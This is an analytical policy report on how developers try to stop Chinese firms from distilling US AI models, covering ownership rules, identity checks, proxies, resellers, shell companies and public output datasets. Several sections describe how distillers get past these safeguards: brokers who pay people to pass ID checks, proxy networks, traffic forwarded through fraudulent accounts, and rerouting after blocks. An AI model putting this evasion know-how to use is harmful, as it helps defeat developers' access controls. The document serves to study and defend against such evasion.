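OpenAI defended its sales by saying "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", according to The News' *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. It does not allow direct use from China. Outside China, it serves some companies with Chinese owners, and even some with headquarters in China, if it can enforce its safeguards and watch for distillation, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI、Google賣AI模型給黑名單陸企！美遏中政策爆漏洞*. OpenAI thus combines a location test with monitoring of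 what customers do. The location test excludes both mainland China and Hong Kong, which Tech Edition listed among the unsupported places whose API traffic OpenAI began blocking in July 2024.

Google told the Financial Times that its AI services were available in both Hong Kong and Singapore, under terms that forbid distillation. It added that geographic limits alone do little to prevent distillation because capable actors can easily get around them. Access in Hong Kong depends on the product. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Google announced on 16 March that it would open the Gemini web app to all users there. But a reply in the forum thread *Is Hong Kong workspace account being discriminated for using AI?* (Debbie_Lum) said that AI Studio, Google's developer service, was unavailable in Hong Kong and recommended using the Gemini API through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A Hong Kong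 company could therefore still use the same models.

### OpenAI's suspension of Alibaba users

OpenAI also disclosed that in June it had suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation. It had reported the activity to the US government, which named Alibaba in its September advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's description of the users does not establish that they worked for the Singapore subsidiary, and a suspicion can justify suspending an account without proving that distillation occurred.

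The suspension can support either side. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and cut off the users it linked to Alibaba, which is how monitoring should work. But it acted after they had received answers, which it could not take back. Anthropic's ownership rule also failed to prevent the campaign of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

The two policies fail in different ways. A developer that serves a subsidiary under its real name knows which company to warn and which accounts to close, but it gives the subsidiary a legitimate reason to send large numbers of requests. If 200 engineers each make 50 requests a day, they receive 10,000 answers daily, twice the number of o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers started from. A few thousand distillation prompts among them would be hard to notice. A developer that refuses the subsidiary removes this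 cover, so anyone who still wants the answers must use false accounts or an intermediary. These also leave traces, but the company behind them is much harder to identify.

### Objections to ownership tests

Ownership tests can exclude companies that have no connection with distillation. Chinese emigrants who start a company in Singapore may raise their first money from Chinese investors because those are the people they know. With three such investors, they could be in TrioCo's position, unable to buy a model that their competitors use. Anthropic's threshold is less crude than a nationality test because it doesn't count the founders' citizenship or the shares they own personally. But the broader control test is vague enough to worry such founders.

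Defenders of a broad rule can point to Manus, where Chinese regulators "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure", according to a lawyer quoted by Fortune. If Beijing can block the sale of a company that has moved to Singapore, it may be able to pressure others. This gives developers a reason to look beyond the place of registration, but it doesn't show that companies founded by emigrants distil models. A developer could reasonably admit such a company after an individual review and monitor its use, while refusing subsidiaries of companies that train competing models.

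The developer may also be unable to find out who the owners are. A company register may show only the immediate shareholder, which could be a nominee or another company in a place that keeps ownership private. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that knows a listed party may own part of a customer must work out the percentage, and if it cannot, it may need a licence before proceeding, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

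A developer could likewise require customers to declare their owners and withhold large-scale access from those that won't. Customers can lie, but a false declaration would strengthen a later fraud claim. The developer would still need a way to verify the declarations. Ownership also changes, so a customer that passes in January may have a Chinese parent by June, and a developer that checks only at sign-up may not learn of the sale until it is reported in the news.

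The lost revenue is easier to estimate. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the new rule would cost the company in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that Anthropic was valued at $183 billion at the time, so it could afford the loss better than most companies. The rule's defenders can argue that a distilled competitor might cost Anthropic more, but nobody has published an estimate that would settle this.

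The loss is harder to justify when a refused customer can go to a rival. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary could not buy Claude openly but could buy OpenAI's and Google's models, so Anthropic gave up revenue while Alibaba kept access to strong models to distill from. A rule binding every American developer would remove this disadvantage. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained to the Financial Times that the Trump administration talked of beating China in AI without adopting export controls that would slow it down. Even under such controls, a Chinese company could still use strong models from developers the controls do not cover.

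## Checking who the customer is: identity verification for API access

A developer that refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies has to find out which of its customers are Chinese-owned, and anyone can type a false name into a sign-up form. Banks have dealt with this problem for decades, and developers have adopted parts of their procedure along with its name, know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

### How a bank would check ChainCo

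Suppose ChainCo, the hypothetical Singapore company with a Chinese parent, applies for API access, and the developer checks it the way a bank checks a new business client. The developer looks up ChainCo's name, address and registration number in the official register and checks the passport of the employee who applied. It then looks for the beneficial owner, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls the company. The developer assigns ChainCo a risk level based on these findings and the company's stated purpose, and that level determines which models ChainCo can use and how heavily.

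After that, the developer monitors whether ChainCo's use fits its stated purpose. If ChainCo said it would translate 3,000 customer emails a day but sends 40,000 maths problems in one night, the developer should ask why. The developer also repeats its earlier checks at intervals, and sooner if ChainCo changes hands.

If API developers copied the banking rules exactly, they would not have to record the name of a customer's parent company, which is what matters most to a developer worried about distillation. The US Treasury's 2016 customer due diligence rule requires banks to identify individuals who own at least 25 per cent of a company, plus one person who runs it. If ChainCo's Chinese parent has thousands of small shareholders, nobody reaches 25 per cent, and the bank need only record a manager in Singapore.

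Timing also matters more for a developer than for a bank, because a bank can freeze a suspicious account with the money still in it, while a developer cannot take back its model's answers. Banks also have a simple trigger for some reports. Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* explains that US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, with the customer's name, address and identity document number. No single request to a model stands out the way a large cash transaction does.

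### What developers ask for in late 2026

*OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would require a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted certain future models. According to help text that a user copied into the forum thread *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, verified organisations could stream answers from o3 and see summaries of the reasoning of o3 and three other models. When GPT-5 followed, unverified organisations could use it but not stream its answers. One developer complained in *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?* that this made no sense.

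Requiring verification for streaming did little to prevent distillation. Streaming delivers an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, which is useful in a chat app but unnecessary for someone storing answers for training. Restricting access to reasoning summaries is more useful, since distillers want the teacher model's reasoning. In June 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* still warned that summaries on the latest models might require verification.

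By November 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* no longer named particular models. OpenAI may require verification of the business, an individual's identity, or both before it gives access to "certain products, features, models, or programs". Each individual can verify only one account or organisation. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters most commonly exploited. In April it began asking some consumer users for ID and live selfies, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. By August, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* described checks on individuals and organisations "for a few use cases", without naming the models or features. The company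 Persona carries out the checks.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published lists of required information don't mention a company's owners. OpenAI and Anthropic may ask about owners in individual cases, but ChainCo could truthfully supply everything on either list without revealing its Chinese parent company.

Google lists lighter conditions for the Gemini API and AI Studio. Users must be in a supported region and at least 18, and may have to verify their age. A hackathon participant's complaint, *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, indicates that Google does verify some identities. The participant said requests were failing during a check, but the error message mentioned an empty prepaid balance.

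| Programme | What it unlocks | What the developer asks for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | certain models and features; reasoning summaries in some cases | legal name, address, tax or registration number, intended use, business documents; physical ID and possibly a selfie |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | fewer refusals of security work on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | planned security work, proof of identity; from individuals also a physical security key |
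| OpenAI Daybreak Red | the same on GPT-6 Astra and newer models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | a separate review, open only to businesses |
| Anthropic verification | certain capabilities, not named | physical ID and possibly a selfie; from organisations also legal name, address and registration number |
| Google AI Studio and Gemini API | ordinary access | supported region, age of at least 18 |

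Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, comes closest to a bank's full procedure, although OpenAI designed it to prevent hacking. OpenAI reviews what applicants intend to do and forbids them to resell access or share it with outsiders. Individuals who remove their security key can lose their approval and must then verify their identity again. OpenAI uses a similar approval process for GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model it released in October 2026 for approved organisations' internal research.

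Anthropic was stricter still with Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. About 40 organisations were getting access in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A developer can know 40 customers individually, but not everyone who buys an ordinary model.

OpenAI limits ordinary API use by usage tier. Its *Changelog* records that it reduced the number of tiers from five to three in October 2026, and that organisations move up automatically as their total purchases grow. A history of paid bills is some evidence that a customer is honest, because stolen cards tend to be discovered. But a well-funded distiller also pays its bills, so it gets a higher limit too.

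### What identity checks add to the cost of a campaign

In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. If each account had needed a fraudulent identity at an assumed price of $50, the identities would have added $1.2 million to the cost, or 7.5 cents per exchange, which a company with the money to train a large model can afford.

The $50 figure is probably too high. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng investigated the trade in Claude accounts in late 2026 and found one shop selling identity checks from 65 yuan (about $10) and another selling them for $20. Much of this trade is in consumer subscriptions, but one broker told Cheng that operators of API proxies and account pools bought from him in batches.

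The cost per exchange is the price of an identity divided by the number of exchanges the buyer gets from it. The developer has little influence over the price, which depends on what people in poor regions will accept for a few minutes' work. But it can limit the number of exchanges. If it stopped each new identity after 100 exchanges, the same campaign would need 160,000 identities.

| Price of an identity | 670 exchanges each | 100 exchanges each |
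|---|---|---|
| $10 | $240,000 (1.5 cents per exchange) | $1.6 million (10 cents) |
| $20 | $480,000 (3 cents) | $3.2 million (20 cents) |
| $50 | $1.2 million (7.5 cents) | $8 million (50 cents) |

Identity checks therefore do little until the developer combines them with a limit per identity. With the lower limit, buying identities at even $10 each costs more in total than buying them at $50 each did without it, and the brokers have to find 160,000 willing people.

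A limit of 100 requests for everyone would be too strict, since a programmer who sends 26 a day would reach it on the fourth day. It makes sense only for customers the developer knows nothing about, and it should rise once their use has matched their stated purpose for a while. Banning accounts quickly has much the same effect. If the developer closes an account after 100 exchanges, the buyer gets only 100 answers for the identity they paid for. This works only if the same person cannot verify another account, which is why OpenAI's rule of one verification per person matters.

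### Borrowed identities and customers who resell

The brokers Cheng describes pay Indonesians to open Claude accounts, buy subscriptions and complete the identity checks. One 24-year-old woman earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, and never learned who would use the account. A student who recruited about 20 people kept 20,000 rupiah per completed job and passed on 30,000. Some brokers had already used the same networks to get customers past the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges.

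In such a case, a check can correctly confirm that the document is genuine and the face matches it, but the developer has identified someone who will never use the model.

Passing the check does not guarantee lasting access. One seller warned that an account might be banned immediately afterwards, and offered no refund. Xiaopai Liu, a Chinese software entrepreneur, told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 Claude accounts. For a while he replaced each one, but he has since added three Gemini accounts and may spend the money on Gemini if he loses another Claude account. Liu wanted Claude for programming, but a distiller with a budget might be more persistent.

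The brokers' methods leave traces. They gave the 24-year-old an email address and a payment card, so a developer may find the same card on the accounts of many unrelated people. It may also see an Indonesian identity card followed by traffic from somewhere else, a selfie from a phone that never appears again, or new accounts that immediately reach their limits. Each of these has innocent explanations, such as a company paying for its employees' accounts with one card or an Indonesian customer travelling abroad. A developer needs several signs together, preferably across several accounts, before it can reasonably close the accounts.

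Real customers who resell access are harder to catch because their documents are valid. A ten-person company that declared an internal coding tool but sends requests around the clock, in six languages and on unrelated subjects, probably has users it has not mentioned. A company with a popular public app would legitimately produce the same traffic, so collecting each customer's declared purpose helps providers tell the two apart. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier for each end user to their requests. This helps an honest company find an abusive user, but a reseller can invent the identifiers.

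### Privacy, exclusion and stolen data

According to Gadget Review, Persona's selfie check also collects templates of facial geometry, which count as biometric data. Several developers on OpenAI's forum refused a selfie check in 2025, and one objected that nobody had mentioned it before taking payment.

Anthropic replies that it does not train models on the data, and that Persona holds the images, which Anthropic views only when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic also promises to use the data only to confirm people's identities, but it allows its partners to use the data for fraud prevention, which is a wider purpose.

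Leaving the images with Persona keeps them out of Anthropic's systems, but someone could still steal them from Persona, and people can't change their faces the way they change a password. Deleting the images quickly would reduce the risk, but a developer that wants to detect one person verifying ten accounts has to keep something to compare, such as a document number or a facial template. The Cato Institute adds that when companies describe their security work, they could reveal to a thief which systems still have weaknesses.

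Identity checks also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. A Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa reported that Anthropic suspended their paid account immediately after they submitted a Russian passport, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Users in Georgia and Armenia with Russian documents described similar experiences. Anthropic's published rules do not exclude Russian citizens abroad, and the company has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the check enforced a stricter rule than Anthropic had announced.

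Other exclusions result from errors. A user in the forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance* failed OpenAI's verification because of a language mismatch in the documents, and learned that the system allowed no second attempt. OpenAI now allows a second attempt in some cases. It also removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process. OpenAI apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

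OpenAI can respond that people who fail organisation verification keep the access they already had. This is a fair response while verification unlocks only extras, but it becomes weaker as more of the best models require verification.

### Proposals to make checks mandatory

Mandatory checks, like a common rule on ownership, would stop customers from moving to a less strict rival. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities and beneficial owners of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

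Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's AI order, on which the reports about training depended. The identity checks also drew on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which he left in place.

The rule would have done little to stop extraction even if it had taken effect, because it covered services on which customers run software of their own choosing, and sending questions to Claude does not involve that. It could have helped at a later stage, when a foreign developer rents American computers to train the student model. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a similar rule in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), with a threshold that would limit it to the largest uses of computing power.

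Later recommendations on distillation have focused on the companies that do it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a 2026 memo from a policy institute, recommends that the Commerce Department consider the risk that distillers rent advanced chips outside China, and favours penalties for distillers. It does not propose identity checks for API customers. The Model Theft Act, which the memo discusses, would have the department publish guidance on preventing extraction but would not require developers to verify anyone's identity.

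The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes a broad mandate, citing the banks' experience. By its figures, bank reporting cost $59 billion in a single year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the US tax authority, about one for every 100,000 reports. It predicts that AI checks would "filter for candor, more so than criminality", because honest companies would disclose everything and dishonest ones would lie.

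The comparison is somewhat unfair. Tax investigations are only one use of bank reports, and a developer that finds a false identity can close the account without waiting for an investigator. Cato also accepts checks when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable models.

An effective mandate would have to cover small customers as well as heavy users, because distillers already split their traffic across accounts. If checks were required only above 10,000 exchanges per account, the average account in the February campaigns would have been exempt, with about one-fifteenth of that number. Banks face a similar problem in reporting large cash transactions, since customers split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 threshold, which Congress has made a crime. Extending checks to small customers would place the burden on those who have the least to do with distillation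 and the most reason to resent the questions.

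## Closing indirect routes: proxies, resellers, clouds and shell companies

A developer's checks cover the person who opens an account, but that person may be relaying requests for thousands of others. If Anthropic refuses the hypothetical ChainCo because of its Chinese parent, ChainCo can try to get Claude from a cloud platform, a reseller or a proxy service. Some of these intermediaries have a contract with Anthropic and would lose money by breaking it. Others sell access without Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic has to find their accounts before it can act against them.

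### What a developer sees through each intermediary

| Intermediary | What it provides | What the developer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | several developers' models, under the platform's own contract | total use, but not always the customer's name or prompts |
| Aggregator | many developers' models through one account | requests from the aggregator's account, with its customers mixed together |
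| Reseller | access bought in bulk and sold in smaller amounts | the reseller, and its customers only if it reports them |
| Proxy service | access through accounts the proxy controls | the proxy's accounts and internet addresses |
| Shared subscription | one flat-rate account divided among several people | one paying customer with heavy use, perhaps from many addresses |
| Shell company | a business name for an owner who wants to stay hidden | a registered company with valid papers |

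Aggregators and proxy services can look alike because both forward requests for a fee. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by what the seller makes public. Aggregators such as OpenRouter disclose where they send requests, while the services the paper calls shadow APIs do not. Shadow APIs also use their own credentials to sell access in regions the developer excludes. A developer can negotiate with an aggregator, but it still needs the aggregator's help to tell the aggregator's customers apart.

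### The routes that agencies and Anthropic have described

A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, says Chinese companies used most of these routes at once. It describes requests sent directly to US developers' APIs, through cloud providers, and through aggregators that automatically obscure who the user is. The companies also used proxies, which the Chinese market calls transfer stations, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of engineers to share. When a US developer blocked one route, operators switched to another automatically, as Stan also reported.

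The proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February also spread its traffic across Anthropic's own API and cloud platforms. Anthropic concluded that such networks have no single point of failure.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) argues that American officials and developers are wrong to see these proxy networks as something Chinese AI companies designed for distillation. It describes a much larger market whose customers include students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary programmers. Both accounts can be true, because a distiller that buys from a busy proxy can hide its requests among those of other customers. But if Qian is right, the proxies would survive even if every AI company stopped buying from them.

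### Kimi questions answered by Claude

A Chinese developer can also act as an intermediary itself. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot AI of forwarding questions from users of its Kimi models to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as its own. In one instance, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic had observed this traffic for ten days, so the average account sent fewer than six requests a day.

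Forwarding customers' questions to Claude gives Moonshot better answers for them and exchanges it can train on. The Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) says Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them. Because real customers ask about whatever they are working on, this traffic is also harder to recognise than the February campaigns, which Anthropic noticed partly because the prompts were so repetitive.

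Anthropic made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. The business outlet Inc. Russia reports more than 12.1 million forwarded requests in 14 days of July 2026, almost 30 times Moonshot's daily rate. According to 林, DeepSeek picked out requests that reached it through other companies' coding tools and forwarded those of selected users.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with both companies. Moonshot declined to comment, and China's Commerce Ministry has said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation have no factual or legal basis. NDTV Profit wrote that Moonshot acted without letting users know, but 林 notes that Anthropic said it did not know what Moonshot had told its customers.

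If the accusation is correct, Moonshot's customers have reason to object too. One of them, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had given Kimi internal code and working access credentials, which then reached Anthropic. Chinese companies and regulators might want to stop such forwarding even if they see nothing wrong with distillation.

In the same report, Anthropic claimed that MiniMax ran a proxy service through an undisclosed shell company, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). A distiller that owns a proxy could earn money from other people's requests while hiding its own among them. An identity check might not reveal this, since the shell company exists and its documents may be genuine.

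### What the grey market charges and delivers

Qian found that proxies usually charge 1 yuan, about 15 US cents, for usage that officially costs $1. Operators keep costs down by exploiting free trial credit and splitting flat-rate subscriptions among many users. Some may also use stolen cards or sell records of customers' conversations, but Qian could not establish how common either practice is.

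There is no census of these services. Zhang and colleagues found 17 by searching the code that accompanies research papers, and traced their use to 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. A search that starts from academic code will miss services that sell mainly to companies or hobbyists.

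The researchers then tested whether three of the services delivered the models they advertised. They put a fixed set of questions to eight models on each service and compared the style of the answers with that of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of honest services, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the eleven failures.

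Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 services and asked questions that the official models usually get right and cheaper ones often get wrong. Answers differed measurably from the official model's at seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price, and at two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the link with price is plausible but not established. At one cheap service, the model sold as Opus 5 scored 41 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the official model, with refusals counted as errors.

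Wu and colleagues included only services that had an English interface and accepted credit cards or PayPal, which excludes many services made for Chinese customers. Passing their test is also weak evidence that a seller supplies the model it advertises. When they simulated a seller that secretly answered a quarter of Astra requests with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test flagged only 4 per cent of the simulations.

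Proxies that secretly substitute a small model for the one requested harm distillers as well as students, because a company that unknowingly trains on the small model's answers wastes its money. The agencies report that Chinese developers check the quality of the data they collect, though mainly to detect countermeasures by the developers whose models they distill. A large distiller also has a reason to use accounts or a proxy it controls rather than rely on someone else's.

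### Duties for resellers, aggregators and clouds

A developer can require each intermediary to include the developer's training ban and its rules on customers' countries and owners in its own contracts, and to impose them on any further resellers. Such terms are easy to draft, but the intermediary loses the customers it must now refuse, and it will resist if a competitor sells a similar model without those rules. The terms should restrain a cloud platform that wants to go on selling the developer's models, but perhaps not a two-person reseller that can close and reopen under another name, or an unauthorised proxy that already breaks the developer's terms by reselling.

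Passing customer data to the developer would address the mixing of traffic. Suppose an aggregator has 10,000 customers who together send a million requests a day, and one of them is a distiller sending 30,000. The developer sees a single account, with the distiller making up 3 per cent of its traffic. If the aggregator attaches a fixed code to each customer's requests, the developer can see that one customer sends 300 times the average. But the distiller could spread its requests across 300 accounts at the aggregator, each sending the average of 100 a day, so the codes help only if the aggregator also checks who its customers are.

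Aggregators and clouds have good reasons to withhold customers' names from a model developer. The developer sells to the same kinds of customers and could use the list to win them over. Customers may have chosen the intermediary to keep the developer from knowing what they were building, and privacy law may limit what the intermediary can share. Sharing a code for each customer instead of a name avoids most of these problems. The intermediary could keep the names and disclose one only when the developer presents evidence of a distillation campaign.

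The developer then needs to know whether the codes and checks are real. An auditor could pick 50 of a reseller's customers and compare their documents, owners and stated purposes with their traffic. Each audit takes staff time and perhaps a fee, which could use up a small reseller's profit, though a large cloud would hardly notice. A reseller will also object to showing its customer list to a supplier that competes with it, which is a reason to use an independent auditor who reports only failures.

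Operators of unauthorised proxies won't admit an auditor, but a developer can buy access from them. It can send a question containing a unique phrase through a proxy, then search its own records for that phrase to identify one of the proxy's accounts. Each purchase would expose only a few accounts out of perhaps thousands, and some questions would never reach the developer because sellers often substitute other models.

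Shared bans are meant to stop customers who lose an account with one provider from moving to another. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to cloud providers and other developers, and the agencies recommend comparing activity across developers, clouds and aggregators. Providers need to act quickly because operators switch routes automatically and, according to Qian, can set up a replacement proxy within hours. An intermediary that bans a customer on a developer's word loses revenue and risks a dispute, often without seeing the evidence. The customer risks more, because one mistaken accusation could cut it off from every major model at once. Warning the intermediary so that it checks its own records is safer than an automatic ban, but slower.

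### Payment controls and liability

Developers can refuse to let one card pay for many unrelated accounts, give less free credit to unknown customers, and cap flat-rate subscriptions so that splitting them among users becomes unprofitable. The agencies advise them to watch for new accounts that reach maximum use immediately and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest. Anthropic also charges persistent abusers for blocked queries, according to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. These controls affect the accounts that proxies buy but not the proxies' income, because Chinese customers pay the proxies in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

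These controls also burden honest customers. Students lose free credit, and people without an ordinary bank card may be unable to buy access. Resellers will resist limits on prepaid balances and shared cards if these payment methods make it easy for new customers to start.

Higher costs would probably drive away hobbyists before distillers. At an assumed official price of two cents an exchange, the campaign that Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba would cost $576,000, compared with about $86,000 at a discounted rate of 15 per cent of that price. Removing the discount would add less than half a million dollars, which wouldn't stop a company of Alibaba's size. Removing it could still help, because a distiller is easier to find when fewer other people use the same proxy.

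Liability would add a penalty for intermediaries that know about a campaign and continue to serve it. If the law requires proof that the intermediary actually knew, a reseller can protect itself by never investigating. If the law also covers intermediaries that should have known, a cloud platform may have to inspect prompts it has promised customers not to read, and it may refuse small foreign customers to be safe. A middle course would give the intermediary a set time to investigate after a developer sends evidence about a particular account, and hold it liable only if it ignored that notice.

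Large intermediaries will object that developers could send poorly supported notices to harm a competing sales channel, so the law would need to penalize that too. The threat of penalties on intermediaries would have the least effect on the anonymous individuals who run most of the services Zhang and colleagues found. It would most affect clouds, payment companies and resellers with assets in the United States, which already have the most reason to cooperate.

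### Displacement to the least protected provider

When one provider tightens its controls, campaigns may move to another with weaker ones. Suppose a distiller sends 10 million requests a month, with 6 million going to developer A, 3 million to developer B and 1 million through an aggregator. A then blocks 90 per cent of the requests it receives, or 5.4 million. If the distiller redirects 5 million of those to B and the aggregator, its total falls by only 4 per cent, although A can truthfully report a 90 per cent reduction.

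In October 2026 Anthropic estimated that its new defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent, and it acknowledged turning away significant revenue. The result is hard to interpret because distillers may have given up or may have moved to OpenAI's or Google's models. Switching would be easy, since the agencies list Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among those that Moonshot distilled.

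Lawfare expects the grey market to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban because there is too much money in it. Even if that forecast is right, the market may deliver less after it adjusts. A campaign that moves to another model has to find new accounts and rewrite its prompts, and it may end up with a weaker teacher. Some moves would even suit the developers, such as a switch to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that is on Moonshot's list and has a licence permitting distillation.

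Showing displacement would require figures from several providers for the same weeks. The most direct sign would be suspected extraction falling at one provider and rising soon afterwards at others, with the same prompts, payment details or internet addresses. Timing alone would not be enough, because MiniMax redirected its traffic when Anthropic released a new model, and a similar shift between developers could look like a response to stricter controls.

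Researchers can use grey-market prices to check whether Anthropic's defences work without relying on the developers. If proxies charged more for Claude after October, or stopped offering it, while their prices for GPT and Gemini stayed the same, the defences were probably making Claude harder to supply. A simultaneous rise in the number of services selling GPT and Gemini would suggest that customers had switched to those models. Researchers would also have to test what the proxies deliver, since a seller that can no longer get Claude may keep selling under that name at the same price but send answers from a cheaper model.

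## Dealing with outputs already in circulation: public datasets and bought conversations

A company can train on Claude's or ChatGPT's answers without an account, a proxy or a reseller if someone else has already collected them. Researchers publish datasets of model answers, users post their conversations, and businesses keep records that they could sell. The open web also contains text written by models.

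### Datasets anyone can download

In March 2023, Stanford researchers paid less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions with answers. They trained a small Meta model on these examples and published the examples as the Alpaca dataset, so anyone could repeat the training without becoming an OpenAI customer. A volunteer group later published a similar dataset, OpenOrca, which is about eighty times as large.

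Other datasets contain real conversations. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, gave people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the exchanges, which became WildChat. LMSYS, a research group that began at Berkeley, collected a million conversations from a website where visitors could try 25 models. All four datasets are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and training data.

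| Dataset | Size | Source of the answers | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 examples | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | CC BY-NC 4.0, non-commercial use only |
| OpenOrca (2023) | about 4.2 million examples | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | MIT, almost no conditions |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) | 1 million conversations | 25 models, including GPT-4 and Claude | its own agreement, which forbids passing on copies |
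| WildChat (2024) | about 1 million conversations | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | ODC-BY, credit required |

The closed models behind these datasets date from 2022 and 2023. Many open-weight models now write better answers, so a developer training a strong model in late 2026 would gain little from the datasets. A similar collection from a current model would be far more useful, especially if it included reasoning traces.

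Users have also published conversations without researchers asking them to. The browser extension ShareGPT let people share their ChatGPT conversations through a link, and in 2023 the LMSYS group trained a model called Vicuna on about 70,000 of them. The group did not release the conversations, and ShareGPT later stopped letting visitors browse them, but other people had already put copies on Hugging Face.

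Model-written text on the web is the hardest source to avoid, because nobody labels it reliably. If a developer trains on 45 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) and chatbots wrote one in a thousand, the new model learns from 45 billion tokens of other models' writing. Most of that would be advertising copy and school essays, without the prompts or reasoning behind them, so it is much less useful per word than a collection made for training. Such text also makes it harder to tell whether a developer deliberately trained on another model's outputs. When DeepSeek's V3 model identified itself as ChatGPT in December 2024, it could have learned to do so from deliberately collected answers or from ordinary web pages.

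### How one collection gets reused

In the Shanghai experiment, reported in *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) picked their o1 answers from outputs they already had, so they did not need to send o1 any new questions. They trained Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples, but the same file could train any number of other models.

In a footnote, the researchers cite OpenAI's terms and say the distillation is for research only and they will not fully disclose it. This is more cautious than publishing the collection, but OpenAI would have no way to tell if someone reused it or passed it on. The researchers also criticise the "widespread but often undisclosed use" of distillation by others trying to replicate o1.

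The Reuters review of November 2026, which also drew on company disclosures and job advertisements, found that such reuse had spread from universities to companies. According to Khaleej Times, Alibaba researchers described in April 2025 using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which was then refined and scored before being used to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, and training a smaller model on these plans to organise such work.

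Reuters also found companies building software to automate the process and specialist workers preparing the material. *EasyDistill* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit of this kind published by Alibaba Cloud. It supports white-box distillation, which needs access to the teacher model's internals, and black-box distillation, which needs only its answers. Such software is equally useful for distilling a model with permission.

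An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents shows why some organisations want stored outputs rather than access to the teacher model. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes a unit of the People's Liberation Army that considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. Its researchers used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that the model could run entirely inside military networks. Closing the unit's OpenAI accounts would not affect that model.

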